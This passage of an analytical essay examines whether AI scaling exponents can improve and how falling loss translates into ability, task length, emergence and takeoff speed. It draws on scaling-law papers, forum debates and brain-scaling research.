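Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that ran a large comparison of datasets, using between 10^20 and 10^22 operations. The paper claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own filtered dataset, while most earlier web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Even gains this large could be constant factors that leave the exponent unchanged. To show that a dataset improves the exponent, researchers would have to find that its advantage over an older one keeps growing as models get larger. They would also need a common test, because the loss on one collection of text isn't comparable with the loss on another.

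### Telling a steeper curve from a lower one

Most of these comparisons depend on fitted curves, and fits over a limited range can give very different exponents. The assumed irreducible loss is one reason. Suppose that a model's total loss is 3.0 and falls to 2.5 with 64 times as much compute. Curves with quite different floors pass through both points:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Fitted exponent | Loss at 8 times the compute | Loss at 4,096 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
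|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.13 | 2.72 | 2.21 | 210 times |
| 2.0 | 0.17 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 64 times |
| 2.2 | 0.24 | 2.69 | 2.31 | 19 times |

Halfway along the measured range, the three curves differ by less than 0.03, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. Yet they imply very different returns to compute. The curve with the steepest exponent also has the highest loss in the long run, because its irreducible loss is higher. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without the irreducible loss assumed in the fit.

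The same problem appears in real data. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) reports that, for an image model trained on up to 500 million examples, exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fitted the learning curve almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions when training continued to between 1 and 2 billion examples. Halving the reducible error takes about 18 times as many examples if the exponent is 0.24, but fewer than 6 times as many if it is 0.40. The paper therefore recommends judging an exponent by how well it predicts results outside the fitted range.

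Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used a fitting method designed for this purpose to compare a smaller and a larger model from each of three families of image networks. The models were trained on a large collection of pictures and then had to classify new kinds of images from a few examples. The larger model had the better exponent in every family. This would contradict step 4 in another way, since scale itself would be improving the returns to data. But the result didn't hold for language. In five language models with up to about a billion parameters, the exponent was close to 1/3 and became slightly smaller as the models grew.

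The exponent can depend on which models go into the curve. In the translation experiments by Hestness and colleagues, two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 once the fit allowed for a floor on the error. The curve for the best model at each amount of data had an exponent of only about 0.13. The error of a fixed-size network levels off when the network runs out of capacity, and fitting that plateau as a floor makes the approach to it look steep. Data and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens) matter too. The transformers of Gundlach and colleagues had a compute exponent of 0.093, and another study with the same tokenizer found 0.092 to 0.106. Chinchilla's exponent was 0.154, with a different tokenizer and different text.

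An error in the irreducible loss probably does not explain the difference between transformers and LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9, and published estimates for similar web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. If 1.9 were too high by 0.2, the apparent exponents would be too large by between 6% and 9%, because the measured losses were far above the irreducible loss. The transformer's exponent was 39% larger than the LSTM's, and the error would affect both in the same direction. The same error would have a much larger effect closer to the irreducible loss, doubling the apparent exponent at a reducible loss of 0.4.

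Chen and colleagues' result is less secure because it depends on a small difference in loss. The saving from model growth rose from 1.55 times to 1.8 times between 10^20 and 1.2 × 10^21 operations, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.5% in the reducible loss if the exponent is 1/6. Their prediction held at eight times the fitted compute. This is the right kind of test, but over that range a slightly larger constant would give nearly the same prediction as a slightly larger exponent. A standard transformer with slightly worse settings at large scale would also make any rival seem to have a better exponent.

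A steeper slope may also be temporary. *Coupled Scaling* notes that real learning curves can bend, flatten for a while or move from one power law to another. A method that makes such a bend happen earlier will show an advantage that grows at first and then stays constant. Every claim of a better exponent therefore calls for caution, but so does every claim that the exponent is fixed, since both rest on a limited range of scales.

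Small experiments are also likely to miss the changes that matter most. Suppose that a new method is only half as efficient as the standard one at 10^17 operations but has an exponent 20% higher. It catches up after a 32-fold increase in compute and, if the trend continues, is about 20 times as efficient at 10^25 operations. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility. Researchers choose which methods to scale up largely from small tests, where methods with a better constant are more likely to pass than those with a better exponent. The long list of methods that changed only the constant is therefore weaker evidence for a fixed exponent than it looks.

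## Does a fixed exponent for prediction error fix the growth of ability?

If step 4 is correct and no design will ever improve the exponent, that determines how prediction error falls as compute grows. But a takeoff concerns what AI systems can do, and the measured scaling law doesn't determine whether a given fall in error brings a small or a large gain in ability. If ability were proportional to one over the reducible loss, which is close to how Ord defines accuracy in his scaling paradox, an exponent of 1/6 for the loss would give ability an exponent of 1/6 as well. If ability instead grew as the twelfth power of one over the reducible loss, its exponent would be 2, and doubling the compute would quadruple ability.

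### From loss to test scores

The simplest way to convert loss into ability is with a straight line. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models' scores on standard tests (benchmarks) with the number of bits per character each model needed to compress text, which is the loss in another unit. Average scores rose almost linearly as the number of bits fell. On each coding benchmark, the correlation was between −0.9 and −1, where −1 is a perfect straight line.

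A linear relation would favour the sceptics. The loss cannot fall below its irreducible part, so a score linear in the loss approaches a ceiling, and the gap to that ceiling closes with the same small exponent. But most smooth curves look straight over a short stretch, and a test capped at 100% can't measure ability beyond that score. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) also questions whether a relation found in ordinary language should hold for code, which has strict syntax and formally defined abstractions.

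Performance on single tasks scales much less regularly than average performance over many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) had already found that loss predicted the average error over many tasks, but left individual tasks to future work. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from 2025, in which loss corresponded to ability across different scales, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the training data stayed the same. So loss may determine ability quite well for a given body of data, but the curve connecting them differs from task to task.

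### Ability as the logarithm of compute

A 2026 post on LessWrong argues that ability grows only as the logarithm of effective compute. It starts from the premise that a model's chance of success at any one task follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from near 0 to near 1, when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. Scores on a typical benchmark go from below 10% to above 90% as effective compute grows roughly tenfold, though the author has seen this take anything from about a threefold to a hundredfold increase.

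Psychologists use the same curve in item response theory, which describes how a person's chance of answering a test question correctly depends on ability. For a typical question, that chance rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. By matching the widths of the two curves, the author estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute is equivalent to 50 IQ points, and considers anything from 25 to 100 plausible.

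At that rate, IQ rises only linearly while compute grows exponentially. Going from 100 to 1000 would take 18 further tenfold increases in effective compute (900/50) and about nine in training data. The author expects about five of the 18 to come from better processors, before conventional computing meets a physical limit on the heat it must release, and guesses that better algorithms will add another five, which leaves a shortfall of eight. Without a large speed-up from self-improvement or economic growth, the author expects AI systems of the early 2030s to have IQs of around 300 to 500.

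The figure of 18 depends heavily on how many IQ points each tenfold increase in effective compute adds. At 100 points it becomes 9, and at 25 it becomes 36. The closest thing to a direct measurement the author found was a project that gives IQ tests to AI models, whose scores rose by only 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as the author assumes, then IQ 1000 is 45 to 60 tenfold increases away. The author treats those scores as a lower bound, because models have uneven skills and some questions are unusually hard for them.

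One reader objected that the curves get their shape from the way benchmarks are designed. Designers publish tests that existing models haven't mastered and that are hard enough to last a while, and progress on a fixed test has to slow down as the score nears 100%. Benchmark curves would therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author replied that the logarithmic axis gives the simplest description, because it makes the curves symmetrical and about equally wide. On an ordinary axis, they would be lopsided and their widths would grow with the compute involved.

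The reply gives a reason for plotting success against the logarithm of compute, but doesn't show that ability itself grows logarithmically. If success follows a logistic curve on that axis, then

odds of success = (C/C₀)^b,

where C₀ is the compute at which the model succeeds half the time. Between 10% and 90%, the odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. If that takes ten times the compute, b is about 1.9. So the curve that the author reads as logarithmic growth in ability is also a power law in which the odds of success grow almost as the square of compute.

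In a later exchange, another reader pointed out that loss follows a power law rather than a logarithm, and that work on compression suggests ability is linear in loss. The author replied that the relationship is linear only over a short range, and that five years of roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute had brought fairly steady progress, not a 100,000-fold increase in anything one would call intelligence. But the author conceded that the comparison with IQ was unjustified. On the most common IQ scales, scores are fitted to a bell curve or defined as ratios, and most scales work only between about 40 and 160. The logarithmic measure may still be valid, but "IQ 1000" has no clear meaning.

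Even by the post's own account, slow growth on this scale can have large effects. The post treats a gap of 100 points as enough for the more capable side to win reliably in any conflict where it can choose the terrain, and estimates that AI gains that much in about two years at the current pace.

### Ability as the length of a task

Long tasks give a very different impression of the same progress. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a system gets each one wrong with probability e, and that a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives

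n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e.

| Error per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this derivation to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets a system manage tasks ten times as long. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%.

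Sinha and colleagues describe task length as growing "hyperbolically" as accuracy approaches 100%, meaning that length is inversely proportional to error, not that it grows hyperbolically over time. If error falls with a fixed exponent, length therefore grows with the same exponent. If the error per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, with an exponent of 1/6, doubling the length would take 64 times the compute, or about twenty months if effective compute grew twelvefold a year. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, reported in 2025 that task length, measured by how long the tasks take people, was doubling about every seven months. For falling errors alone to explain that rate with the same growth in compute, the error per step would have to fall with an exponent of about 0.48. So either errors on these tasks are falling much faster than the loss, perhaps because of training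 that the scaling law leaves out, or the simple model is wrong.

The model assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from an error. To test language models on long tasks, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn the language model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the accuracy of the best of these open models, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer directly. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones.

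The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of mistakes. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. With mistakes in the record, they made more mistakes of their own, and making the models larger did not help. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

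Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions leading models of 2025 could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error every 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one every 1,900. Their accuracies per step would be 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that a short test would be unlikely to detect. But adding numbers is very different from running a project, and models get no credit on this measure for correcting a mistake.

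Recovering from errors can matter more than how often they occur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation for an agent that has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step. Once it has gone wrong, each further step has a 5% chance of making the damage permanent. If the agent never corrects itself, it has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without permanent failure. If it has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error, that rises to about 60%, even with the same 3% error rate.

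Agents seem to have a lot of room to improve at correcting their mistakes. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it does not show how often agents recover. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise concludes that the main difficulty is finding and correcting the first error, rather than how often errors occur.

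More accurate models may not be better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. One explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The survey also notes that agents running a simulated vending-machine business mostly either did well or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. It therefore treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline rather than an established law.

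### Does failure become less likely as a task goes on?

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next minute given success so far, is roughly constant, with minutes measured by how long the task would take a person. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, and the task length it can manage with 99% reliability should be about 1/70 of its half-life.

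In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this proposal after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted curves of the form

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where t is the task's length and s sets the scale. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is below 1 it falls as the task continues. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard rate implies that it is 99% reliable on tasks of about nine minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies about half a minute. METR uses a different curve that fits slightly better and gives a 99% length twenty times that of Hamilton's. Ord concludes that lengths at this reliability, which much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

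Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a falling curve of this kind even if an agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The average success rate is 56% for 20-minute tasks and 41% for 40-minute tasks. A single constant hazard rate that gave 56% at 20 minutes would give only 31% at 40. The average falls more slowly even though the hazard rate within each task is constant.

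Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish between these explanations, but that repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a comparable task twice as long succeeds. If the success rate falls to that level before the task length doubles, the hazard rises with length. For five leading models in METR's original task suite, the repeated runs pointed to a rising hazard. In a newer suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also relies on assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer.

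*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as the exponential of an Elo rating, without using steps. Elo is the chess scale on which a fixed difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. If an agent's rating rises by the same amount each year, the length of task it can handle grows exponentially. The steady climb in the LessWrong post and the rapid doubling of task length can therefore describe the same progress.

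### Abilities that appear suddenly

Multiplying many chances together can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which began when Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, were absent from small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric might only make the improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. As the accuracy for each token rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

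Later work partly supports this reply. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that a careful choice of metric removes some, but not all, of the irregularity. Another response is to define emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a definition under which an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss do not. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also says that emergence often reflects a threshold in the loss. On this view, an ability can appear at a particular loss even though the loss falls smoothly.

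Chance explains some of the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On some tasks the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the proportions shifted gradually with scale. With only one run at each size, this can look like a sudden breakthrough. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of loss, so the metric wasn't responsible for them.

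*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mechanism for such jumps. It covers ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model. At the same point, several parts of the model began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. Inserting those attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs succeeded.

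These results come from small models and simple tasks, but they show that an ability can arrive abruptly even on a smooth metric. It is less clear whether such jumps can be predicted. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a warning sign that typically appeared about 84% of the way to the jump. The method covers only small models and abilities whose precursors researchers already know, so it offers little help in predicting an unfamiliar ability in a leading model.

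A sudden gain in one ability is not a takeoff. If thousands of abilities appear at different times, their sum can grow smoothly. The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues produces a smooth loss curve from separate skills in this way. A jump would matter more if it improved performance on many tasks at once. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reserves the term "emergent intelligence" for something like this, the internal use of coarse-grained descriptions to solve a broad range of problems, and considers it unproven in language models. This proposal also reverses the compression argument, because the ability to leave out detail might itself appear suddenly.

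### Ability as economic or scientific value

An average score may not reflect the thresholds that determine how useful a system is. A translation program that gets 90% of sentences right may help a tourist a lot but be useless for contracts. In science, even a very low success rate can be useful when a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a system has a 0.01% chance of proving a theorem, 100 independent attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a proof. At 1% per attempt, that chance rises to 63%. On the odds formula for a typical benchmark, raising the success rate per attempt from 0.01% to 1% takes about eleven times the compute.

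The LessWrong post makes a similar point about repeated attempts. Its author expects the first systems that reach a new level of difficulty to find many easy discoveries there, but agrees with a reader that nobody knows how valuable the problems at each level are. Attempts by the same model may also fail for the same reason, in which case repeating them adds much less.

For routine work, the threshold depends on how much a failed attempt costs. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's half-life model with the cost of running an agent. If an agent has a half-life of one hour, each attempt costs a tenth of what a person would charge, and the user can check for free whether it succeeded, then the expected number of attempts is 2 for a one-hour task, 4 for a two-hour task and 10 for a 3.3-hour task, at which point the agent costs as much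 as the person. At 6.6 hours it costs ten times as much. Cutting the agent's price by another factor of ten would only double the break-even length, to 6.6 hours, and doubling the half-life would do the same without a price cut.

The post concludes that only reliability matters and that cheaper computation can't shift the boundary much. This holds if the agent has to start again after every failure. If someone can check the work each hour, a six-hour task takes an expected 12 hours of attempts, compared with 384 if the only check comes at the end. Better checking could therefore make much longer tasks worthwhile without changing the model's loss or error rate.

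### The same curve on four scales

A single loss curve can illustrate the effect of the choice of measure. Suppose a model's total loss is 3, of which 2 is irreducible, and the exponent for compute is 1/6. Suppose also that the model initially gets 1% of steps wrong, that this error rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, and that errors are independent.

| Effective compute | Total loss | Halvings of reducible loss | Task length at 50% success | Success on a 1,000-step task |
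|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 69 steps | 0.004% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 1 | 138 steps | 0.7% |
| 4,096 | 2.25 | 2 | 277 steps | 8% |
| 262,144 | 2.125 | 3 | 554 steps | 29% |
| 16.8 million | 2.0625 | 4 | 1,109 steps | 54% |

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, each row comes about twenty months after the last. Progress appears to flatten out on a plot of total loss over time. The number of halvings, a logarithmic measure of compute, rises in a straight line. Task length grows exponentially, and success on the long task rises more than a hundredfold between the first two rows.

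None of these curves contains a takeoff point, however steep it looks, because the rows arrive at a constant interval. If that interval shrank, all the curves would steepen. A logarithmic scale can make that change look milder but cannot remove it. The LessWrong post acknowledges that if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too.

The most relevant measure for takeoff is therefore how much AI systems shorten the time to the next doubling of effective compute. Test scores and task lengths are only indirect evidence of this. An agent might double the length of the tasks it can complete but barely speed up research, because people still have to choose the experiments and check the results. A smaller gain could speed up research much more if it let the agent finish whole experiments that previously needed a person at one stage.

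## How much could better constants alone achieve?

Even if step 4 is correct and no design will ever change the exponent, AI systems can still improve by using more compute or by lowering the coefficient. How much lowering the coefficient could achieve depends on how far it can fall and how much each reduction helps. The usual test case is human evolution, because people accomplish far more than other apes with a brain built on much the same plan.

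### A scaled-up primate brain

In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) disputed the common view that the human brain is exceptional. Her laboratory turned brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counted the cells. The human brain had about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected in a primate brain of its size. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception and reasoning, made up 82% of the brain's mass but held only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals.

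Gorillas and orangutans follow the same scaling rules, as Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) found in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, and their brains are about a third the size of ours. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* gives a gorilla about 30 billion neurons. The usual human figure of 86 billion is less certain than most textbooks imply. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it comes from four men's brains, which is only enough to place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group's counts from five women's brains put the average between 61 and 73 billion. People therefore have roughly two to three times as many neurons as gorillas.

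Some animals have more neurons than people do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion in an African elephant, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, while a person has about 16 billion in the cortex alone.

Primates also pack neurons more efficiently than rodents do. As rodent brains get larger, their mass grows faster than their number of neurons, whereas in primates the two grow in proportion. Primates therefore did evolve a better exponent for the relation between brain mass and neurons. A capuchin monkey has a far richer range of behaviour than a capybara, a giant rodent, although its brain weighs 52 grams and the capybara's weighs 75. But this exponent describes how much brain mass a given number of neurons requires, not how well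 the brain learns, so it doesn't refute step 3.

Nobody has measured a scaling law for learning in brains. But if neurons acted like a language model's parameters, with an exponent of 1/3, tripling their number would cut the part of the reducible loss due to limited size by 31%. That seems a small improvement to account for the difference between chimpanzees, which use sticks to catch termites, and humans, who have walked on the Moon. Either a small improvement in prediction can have enormous practical effects, or something other than brain size made most of the difference.

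### What language and culture add

The AI researcher François Chollet argued for the second explanation in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". In his view most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so a machine with a better brain would still depend on the slow progress of civilisation. He added that people with very high IQs do not gain proportionally more power over the world.

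Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly objects that Chollet's reasoning would have ruled out humans. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and the cleverest chimpanzee has little more power than the others, yet a somewhat different ape took over the planet.

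Yudkowsky also argues that evolution would not have kept enlarging the brain, which uses a lot of energy, for millions of years unless the extra neurons were worth it. He infers that returns to brain size were rising during this period. The evidence does not establish this, because energy may have become easier to obtain. A gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day to supply its brain, while cooked food yields more calories for less effort. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors escaped an energy limit that still restricts other apes. Extra neurons could then have been worth growing even if each one added less than the last.

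Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, offers a more precise version of the cultural explanation in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). ("Foom" is slang for a takeoff within days or hours.) An animal learns for one lifetime, and most of what it learned dies with it. Language lets each person learn from summaries of earlier people's experience, so the amount of data available to one brain grows with the civilisation. Cannell thinks a species can make this transition only once. Language models already train on what people have written, so he does not expect AI to repeat the human leap.

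In a scaling law, culture corresponds to more and better data. If limited size and limited data each account for half of a brain's reducible loss, tripling the number of neurons cuts that loss by only 15%, and no number of neurons can cut it by more than half. A species that enlarged its brain without acquiring language would soon run short of data. But culture alone is not enough either, since no chimpanzee that researchers raised in a human home learned a full human language. Larger brains and culture probably multiplied each other's effects, and neither explanation requires a better exponent.

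Cannell's claim that the transition happens only once is the weakest part of his account. One reader replied that people had fire and stone tools long before farming, and that new ideas rather than new genes set off the Industrial Revolution. Another pointed out that language transmits knowledge very imperfectly, so much of a great scientist's skill dies with the scientist. Cannell accepted that cultural progress came in stages and that much skill is lost, but he thinks people have already written down most of the knowledge that matters.

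A trained AI system can be copied with all its skills intact, which no teacher can do for a student. Yudkowsky gives a 1999 chess game as a suggestive example of how badly human minds combine. The champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an internet forum. Copying trained models and linking them closely could therefore bring a large gain without making any single model a better learner.

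### Why do people with similar brains differ so much?

The gap in ability between people is similarly puzzling. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a LessWrong post, notes that human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, which should make little difference under a scaling law. Yet some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple puzzles.

Brain volume may be a poor guide to the number of neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) found no link between the two among individual mice. Of the five women's brains that Goriely discusses, the second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports three studies in which the number of neurons in the human cortex varied by a factor of two or more, in one case from 10 to 25 billion.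 Some of that spread may be measurement error. If most of it is real, the number varies nearly as much among people as it does between people and gorillas, which would count against explaining human achievement by the number of neurons alone.

Even a 2.5-fold difference would lower the size-limited part of the loss by only 26% under an exponent of 1/3. The post considers four ways to resolve the puzzle:

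- Small differences in loss might produce large differences in the tasks a person can do.
- The differences between people might be small on an objective scale, and seem large because tests concentrate on tasks that some people can do and others can't.
- Harmful mutations might make neural signals noisier in some people.
- Brains might differ in architecture, and so have different scaling coefficients.

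The author favours a combination of the first and third, with a little of the second. Noise would hurt most in long chains of reasoning, where small error rates compound. Readers suggested that a child who enjoys mathematics will spend years practising it, and so learn from different data. They also suggested that genes may affect settings like the brain's learning rate. In a neural network, such settings can change performance without making the network larger.

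Better constants could matter a great deal under all these explanations, but the explanations differ on how much improvement remains. Cannell thinks human ability levels off near its top. He argues that about 100 billion people have lived and none seems to have been ten times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. Yudkowsky answers that people are all variants of one design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution could hardly select for it. Complex abilities therefore spread to everyone or don't develop at all. On this view, the human range shows what adjusting one design can do but is little evidence about other designs.

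### Learning from less data

People also learn from far less text than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by age 13. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as many. If the difference lies entirely in the constant and the exponent for data is 1/3, matching a child's efficiency could cut the data-limited part of a model's loss by a factor of about 46.

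The comparison overstates how efficiently children learn in some ways. Children also see, touch and experiment, they inherit brains that evolution has prepared for language, and they learn far fewer facts than a language model. Greater data efficiency doesn't necessarily save compute. Cannell estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^24 to 10^26 operations while it learns over about 32 years, and that GPT-4's training took about 10^25. By his figures, the brain uses much less data but about as much computation. Matching the brain's data efficiency would help most where data are scarce, as in the study of a rare disease.

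A system that can generate its own data can succeed without learning efficiently. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human play at Go after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky cites this as proof that the best human performance sets no limit on machines. Cannell replies that such programs play far more games than any person could in a lifetime, and that a computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation. Mathematics and programming share some of this advantage, because a computer can check many answers automatically. Biology mostly lacks it, because cells take time to grow.

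### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from a gain of about 10% to a threefold gain. Ord's figure from Epoch AI is at the top of this range. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.5 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain over the same period, or 2.1 a year. The table applies each rate for ten years, with an exponent of 1/6 and no increase in physical compute.

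| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over ten years | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Ord | 3 times | 59,000 times | 84% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.5 times | 9,500 times | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of 2023 models | 2.1 times | 1,700 times | 71% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | 1.2 times | 6 times | 26% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, without the transformer or the new balance of model size and data | 1.1 times | 2.6 times | 15% |

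The biggest reason the estimates disagree is that researchers make the comparison at different scales, and the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale saving of 7.9 times, spread over the same eleven years, is a factor of about 1.2 a year. Their range of 485 to 35,860 times for 2023 models is a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 a year.

Estimates also differ in what they count. A comparison of architectures on the same text leaves out gains from better data. One group claimed a tenfold gain from its filtered dataset, which would add 23% a year if spread over eleven years. A study of loss on ordinary text can also miss the benefit of training models to reason before they answer.

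The last row of the table is awkward for defenders of step 4. Anyone who dismisses the transformer as a one-off should expect architectures and optimisers to improve much more slowly than the headline rates imply. Most future gains would then have to come from better data and better training for specific tasks.

### How much computation can physics allow?

Hardware has a firmer limit than software. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

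E = kT·ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. Ordinary computers erase bits constantly, because most of their operations overwrite earlier results.

Cannell and Yudkowsky disagree about how close the brain comes to such limits. Yudkowsky, as Cannell quotes him, says that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10^14 operations a second at its synapses, the connections between neurons, on about 10 watts, or 10^(−13) joules per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave 10^(−19) joules per operation, enough to erase about 33 bits at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. But each operation has to read a stored value, multiply it and write a result, and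 a reliable circuit needs more than the minimum energy, so Cannell concludes that no ordinary computer could achieve a millionfold improvement.

A reversible computer could in principle escape Landauer's bound by never erasing information. Cannell expects such machines to be slow, large and vulnerable to noise. A reader suggested that partly reversible circuits might approach the limit gradually, but Cannell answered that such circuits are mainly research designs and that leading chips don't use them.

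Today's chips can still become much more energy-efficient before they reach the physical limit. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second on about 700 watts uses 7 × 10^(−13) joules per operation. Cannell treats the brain's activity as equivalent to about 10^16 such operations a second, or 10^(−15) joules each. If he is right, the brain is about 700 times as efficient as the processor. The minimum energy for erasing a single bit is more than 200 million times lower than the processor's energy per operation, but any useful multiplication erases more than one bit.

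### Is there one general method to improve?

How much a better algorithm can achieve also depends on how widely it applies. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts compact general intelligence, where a single method works across most real problems, with an ensemble of many specialised methods. Improving the single method improves everything, while progress in one area of an ensemble does little for the others. Suppose a system's work is spread evenly over 1,000 fields. A 10% improvement in a shared method raises the total by 10%, but the same improvement in a method used in only one field raises it by 0.01%. The post concludes that takeoff would be much slower if intelligence is an ensemble.

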